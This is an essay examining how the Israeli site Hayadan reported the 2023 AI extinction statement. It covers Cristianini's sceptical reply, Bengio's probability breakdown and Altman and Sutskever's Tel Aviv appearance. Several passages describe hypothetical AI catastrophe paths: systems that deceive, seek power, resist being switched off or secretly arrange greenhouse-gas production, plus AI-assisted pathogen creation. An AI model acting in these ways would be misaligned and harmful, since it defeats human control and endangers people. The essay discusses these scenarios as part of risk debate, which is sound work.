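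Hinton had already faced this accusation in his interview with Metz. When people used to ask him how he could work on something so dangerous, he would answer with Robert Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. By May 2023 he had stopped saying that. He told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

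## The sceptical reply and the OpenAI leaders' visit to Tel Aviv

Hayadan published its first criticism of the extinction statement, by Nello Cristianini of the University of Bath, on 4 June, four days after reporting the statement. The site translated his essay on the Nobel prizes the following year. On 7 and 8 June Blizovsky reported on a visit to Tel Aviv University by two signatories, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever.

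### Cristianini's complaint

Hayadan's *If we are going to label artificial intelligence as a cause of extinction* is a translation of an essay for The Conversation. The American site Freethink republished the English original as *If we're going to label AI an "extinction risk"*, and the two match paragraph by paragraph. Blizovsky added a note that the 22-word statement has only 18 words in Hebrew, and an image he made with OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Cristianini listed among the risks that people might become "unable to self-govern", but in Hayadan's English version they become able to. The negative may have been lost when the Hebrew was translated back into English.

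Cristianini accepted that AI carries serious risks and that the signatories meant well. But he complained that they had warned of extinction without offering a "tangible scenario" for it. He looked for one in the pause letter, on the website of the Center for AI Safety and in Altman's testimony to the US Senate.

He quoted the letter's questions about propaganda, jobs, nonhuman minds and loss of control, and wrote that none of them outlines a specific path to extinction. He did not argue against them one by one, although being replaced by nonhuman minds is at least the beginning of a path. He also described the letter as a request to pause the "deployment" of AI, but it asked laboratories to stop training more powerful systems. Hayadan's translation repeats the mistake, although Blizovsky had described the demand correctly in March.

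Cristianini named four of the eight kinds of risk listed on the centre's website: weapons, manipulation of the news, the loss of people's ability to govern themselves, and help for oppressive regimes. He could see how weapons might cause extinction, but he thought the centre was mainly worried about chemical weapons, which treaties already ban. He could not see how the rest could cause extinction.

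DigitalRosh's *8 Examples of AI Risk* reproduces the centre's list, including the four risks that Cristianini left out and covered with "and so on". These are systems that pursue a flawed objective at people's expense, systems that develop unexpected goals, systems that deceive, and systems that seek power. All four concern AI escaping human control, which is central to the argument that AI could cause human extinction. In fairness to him, the list gives each risk only a sentence or so and doesn't mention anyone dying.

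Altman's testimony on 16 May was his best example. Senators twice asked the head of the best-known AI company for his worst-case scenario, and he finally said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". He could not, or would not, be more specific.

Like Cristianini, the AI researcher Gary Marcus was sceptical. He said in an interview that he was not very worried about extinction for now "because the scenarios are not that concrete". AFP published the remark in Jammot's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus* (2023), on the day Cristianini's article appeared in Hayadan.

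### Whether a missing path means a low risk

The lack of a roadmap would be good evidence of a low risk if people had searched hard for one and found that no route would work, but in June 2023 few had searched. A later article in Scientific American describes such an attempt. In one of its scenarios, an AI secretly arranges the production of enough very potent greenhouse gases to leave the Earth uninhabitable. This would take a few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year. The article concludes that none of its scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be "immensely challenging" to carry out. This is mildly reassuring, and it is much better evidence than the lack of a roadmap in a 22-word statement.

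Cristianini also went too far when he wrote that the signatories had offered no scenario. Yoshua Bengio had published an essay on the subject, *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), a week before the statement.

Bengio went further in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, which he wrote later in June. Rather than describe one path in detail, he broke the risk into four claims and asked readers to put a probability on each, assuming no major new regulation:

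- A: within ten years, people will know how to build an AI that outperforms humans at a vast array of tasks, at a cost a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example by giving it a strong drive to preserve itself.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will prevent a catastrophe.

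The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, if they are independent. For illustration, suppose A has a probability of 50%, B and C 20% each, and D 90%. The risk is 1.8%. If the defences are only 50% likely to work, it rises to 9%.

The method lets people disagree about one step without knowing exactly how an attack would unfold. It also points to a possible course of action, which Cristianini had said was missing. Bengio calculated that cutting the number of people with access to such systems by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. But he counts severe damage to democracy and human rights as catastrophes, so the result is not a probability of extinction.

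*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), the Center for AI Safety's reply of the same month, described a concrete path to catastrophe. It cited an estimate that 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens. The cost of making DNA to order was halving about every 15 months. An AI assistant could give the skills to far more people, and one of them could release a disease that spreads around the world before anyone mounts a defence.

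This largely answers Cristianini's point about chemical weapons. A treaty does little to restrain a cult like Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, and a pathogen, unlike a nerve agent, spreads by itself. Still, Hendrycks and colleagues described a pandemic that kills "millions, perhaps billions". They asserted that it could threaten humanity's existence but did not explain how it would reach everyone.

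The more fundamental reply is that nobody should expect a detailed path. Stuart Russell, another signatory, asked the Senate that July how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than they are. He said this question had been the subject of his last decade of research (Russell, 2023). Bengio added that it is hard to predict what something much smarter than us would do. If they are right, our failure to describe a path is little evidence that none exists. This reply seems correct as far as it goes, but it assumes that someone will build such a system and that its goals will conflict with ours, and both claims need evidence.

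So Cristianini showed that the signatories had specified the risk poorly, not that it was low. He never quite said it was low, though his appeal for "a sense of proportion" pushes readers towards that conclusion. His demand for detail is still a good one, because the remedy depends on how the harm would happen. Screening orders for DNA, for example, would do nothing about a system that resists being switched off. Progress has been slow, and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviewed the research and found that the ways of categorising these risks still seemed "fairly subjective".

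### Readers fill the gap

Hayadan's page gives a count of seven comments on the article but displays six. The first describes the scenario Cristianini had asked for, in which a lone terrorist who hates humanity uses the knowledge in a language model to develop a biological weapon. The commenter thinks a group could already do this, and that with a good enough model an 18-year-old could do it alone instead of shooting up his school. Hendrycks and colleagues described essentially the same path.

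Another reader says they don't understand the article, since there is already a lively discussion of concrete dangers in English, and names Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned about AI. A third complains that the article never gives the answer promised in the headline, which is a little unfair because the headline is a request for an answer.

In the longest comment, a reader worries about the opposite danger, that "excessive hysteria" (in translation) will hold back AI when medicine badly needs it, and mentions a mother nearby who is dying while her children say goodbye. Of the other two comments, one is from a reader who expects human stupidity to save us, and the other is about the decline of human abilities.

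### Altman and Sutskever on stage

On Monday 5 June Altman and Sutskever spoke for an hour at Tel Aviv University. Demand was so high that the organisers withdrew many tickets, according to ISRAEL21c's *‘There’s never been a better time to be an entrepreneur’*. Nadav Cohen, a computer scientist at the university, interviewed them, and then the audience asked questions. Blizovsky, who had covered the pause letter and the extinction statement from documents, now heard two signatories in person. He also took the photograph for his first report, *Sam Altman CEO of OPEN AI*.

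Cohen asked about three threats: job losses, the use of AI as a weapon (for instance, by a single hacker doing the work of many), and an AI that gets out of control and perhaps causes human extinction.

On jobs, Sutskever said that AI was already writing functions for programmers and that image generators had taken income from artists. Altman was more optimistic. He expected programmers to become twice as productive, and pointed out that chess was more popular than ever, decades after a computer beat the world champion. The comparison is weak, because people watch chess for the players, but companies buy software to use it. Both men thought society would need a new "socio-economic contract", but Hayadan gives no details. Blizovsky had published another article on AI and jobs on 4 June, but only its summary in Hayadan's AI archive could be found.

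On weapons, Hayadan reported that AI could not yet do such damage but might in future. Gan-El's Ynet article, *OpenAI's chief scientist*, quoted a more striking answer from Sutskever, that a much more advanced AI could cure all disease or "create a disease much worse than has ever been before". Three days earlier, Hayadan had published the claim that the signatories could offer no scenario. Sutskever, a signatory, had now named the most plausible one, which Blizovsky reduced to a mention of unconventional weapons.

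### Who said what

Hayadan's report says Altman called it a big mistake to build AI that people do not understand. But Gan-El attributed the remark to Sutskever, and worded it as a warning against superintelligence "that you don't know how to control". All Israel News also credited Sutskever. Longport's *OpenAI founder and chief scientist share the stage* (2023), a machine-translated transcript without speakers' names, supports that attribution, because the next speaker agrees completely with the remark and then makes Altman's comparison with chess.

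Blizovsky's two reports contain other apparent mix-ups:

| Remark | Speaker in Hayadan | Speaker elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building AI we can't control or understand would be a big mistake | Altman | Sutskever (Gan-El, All Israel News) |
| Something must soften the blow of lost jobs | Cohen | Sutskever (Gan-El) |
| AI will help us understand the mysteries of the universe | Sutskever | Altman (Gan-El, ISRAEL21c) |

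Machine translation rarely swaps speakers, so the errors are probably Blizovsky's. Hayadan attributed Sutskever's warning, the bluntest of the visit, to Altman and some of Altman's optimism to Sutskever. This matters because the two men differed in emphasis. A year later, Globes' *Safe Superintelligence seeks Tel Aviv talent* recalled that Altman had spoken mainly about the benefits of AI. By then Sutskever had tried and failed to oust Altman, and had left OpenAI to start his own company.

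### Regulation, but later

Hayadan was more accurate about Altman's views on regulation. It reported that he repeated his call for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency but opposed heavy regulation "right now". AFP's *AI boss says 'heavy regulation' now could block progress* (2023) includes the same two points and adds his reasoning that the world might have to confront superintelligence within a decade, which was not long for institutions to adapt. This is clearer than the vague programme in Blizovsky's report of 31 May.

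According to Longport, Altman was responding to the moderator, who had mentioned that Altman signed the extinction statement and suggested that companies like OpenAI should perhaps act on the threat. Blizovsky reported Altman's reply but not the moderator's remarks, and his article does not mention the statement.

Other Israeli journalists were more suspicious of Altman. CTech's *Don't play it again, Sam*, from around the same time, argued that AI executives encouraged fear of distant threats to distract from present harm. It noted that Altman had said OpenAI would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned rules, and had since backed down. A reader who knew this might have been more sceptical of his reasons for opposing heavy regulation.

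Blizovsky also left out the audience's questions. The sharpest came from Dror Globerman, a technology journalist, who asked why OpenAI's leaders kept building AI if they believed it was dangerous. All Israel News' *OpenAI CEO tells Israelis the pursuit of digital superintelligence* includes Altman's answer. He spoke of "a moral duty" to end poverty and disease, and said that the technology was "unstoppable", so people had to manage the risk. A Hayadan reader had made much the same accusation under the site's 31 May report. Blizovsky was present when Altman answered it, but did not report the answer.

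### What is left for universities

In Blizovsky's second report, *OPEN AI Chief Scientist Ilya Sutzkaber*, Sutskever said that universities used to do the most innovative AI research but had fallen behind because they lacked computing power and an engineering culture. He said they could still make a dramatic contribution by working out what neural networks are, how they work, and how to control and measure them. According to him, it was impossible even to measure the networks' quality. Research on these questions, he said, needed neither a huge computing cluster nor a large team of engineers.

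The summary in Hayadan's AI archive includes "ethical questions" among the universities' tasks. Neither the article nor Longport's transcript of this part of the conversation lists them as a task, so Blizovsky probably added them.

Sutskever's list of unsolved problems, published in a June article about the role of universities, is also the best support Hayadan published for the pause letter's point about control. In it, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, more or less conceded that point, which Blizovsky had left out in March.

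Altman said academics should worry less about the number of papers and more about the most important problems, and he offered them access to OpenAI's models. The offer was useful, but it would make researchers dependent on the company whose products they were supposed to measure.

The report ends with climate change, which Sutskever expected future AI to solve with efficient carbon capture, cheap energy and cheap manufacturing. Analytics India Magazine's *When Sam Altman was Stumped* called this "fantastical thinking", because many experts doubt carbon capture itself. Blizovsky, who often writes about climate, did not challenge the claim.

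Neither report includes an Israeli researcher disputing what was said. Cohen raised the threats, including extinction, but did not challenge the answers, and Blizovsky quoted nobody who was not on stage. Criticism from the host university came later, when Zalmanson wrote in *The Double Language of the AI Race* of a "glaring and deeper contradiction" in Altman's public message.

The first report drew no comments and the second drew two. One reader joked that ChatGPT would have written the article with fewer errors, though perhaps not yet in Hebrew. The other disagreed with Sutskever, writing that whether universities can afford computing power depends on governments' priorities, and that the Weizmann Institute once spent about a fifth of its budget on one of the world's first computers.
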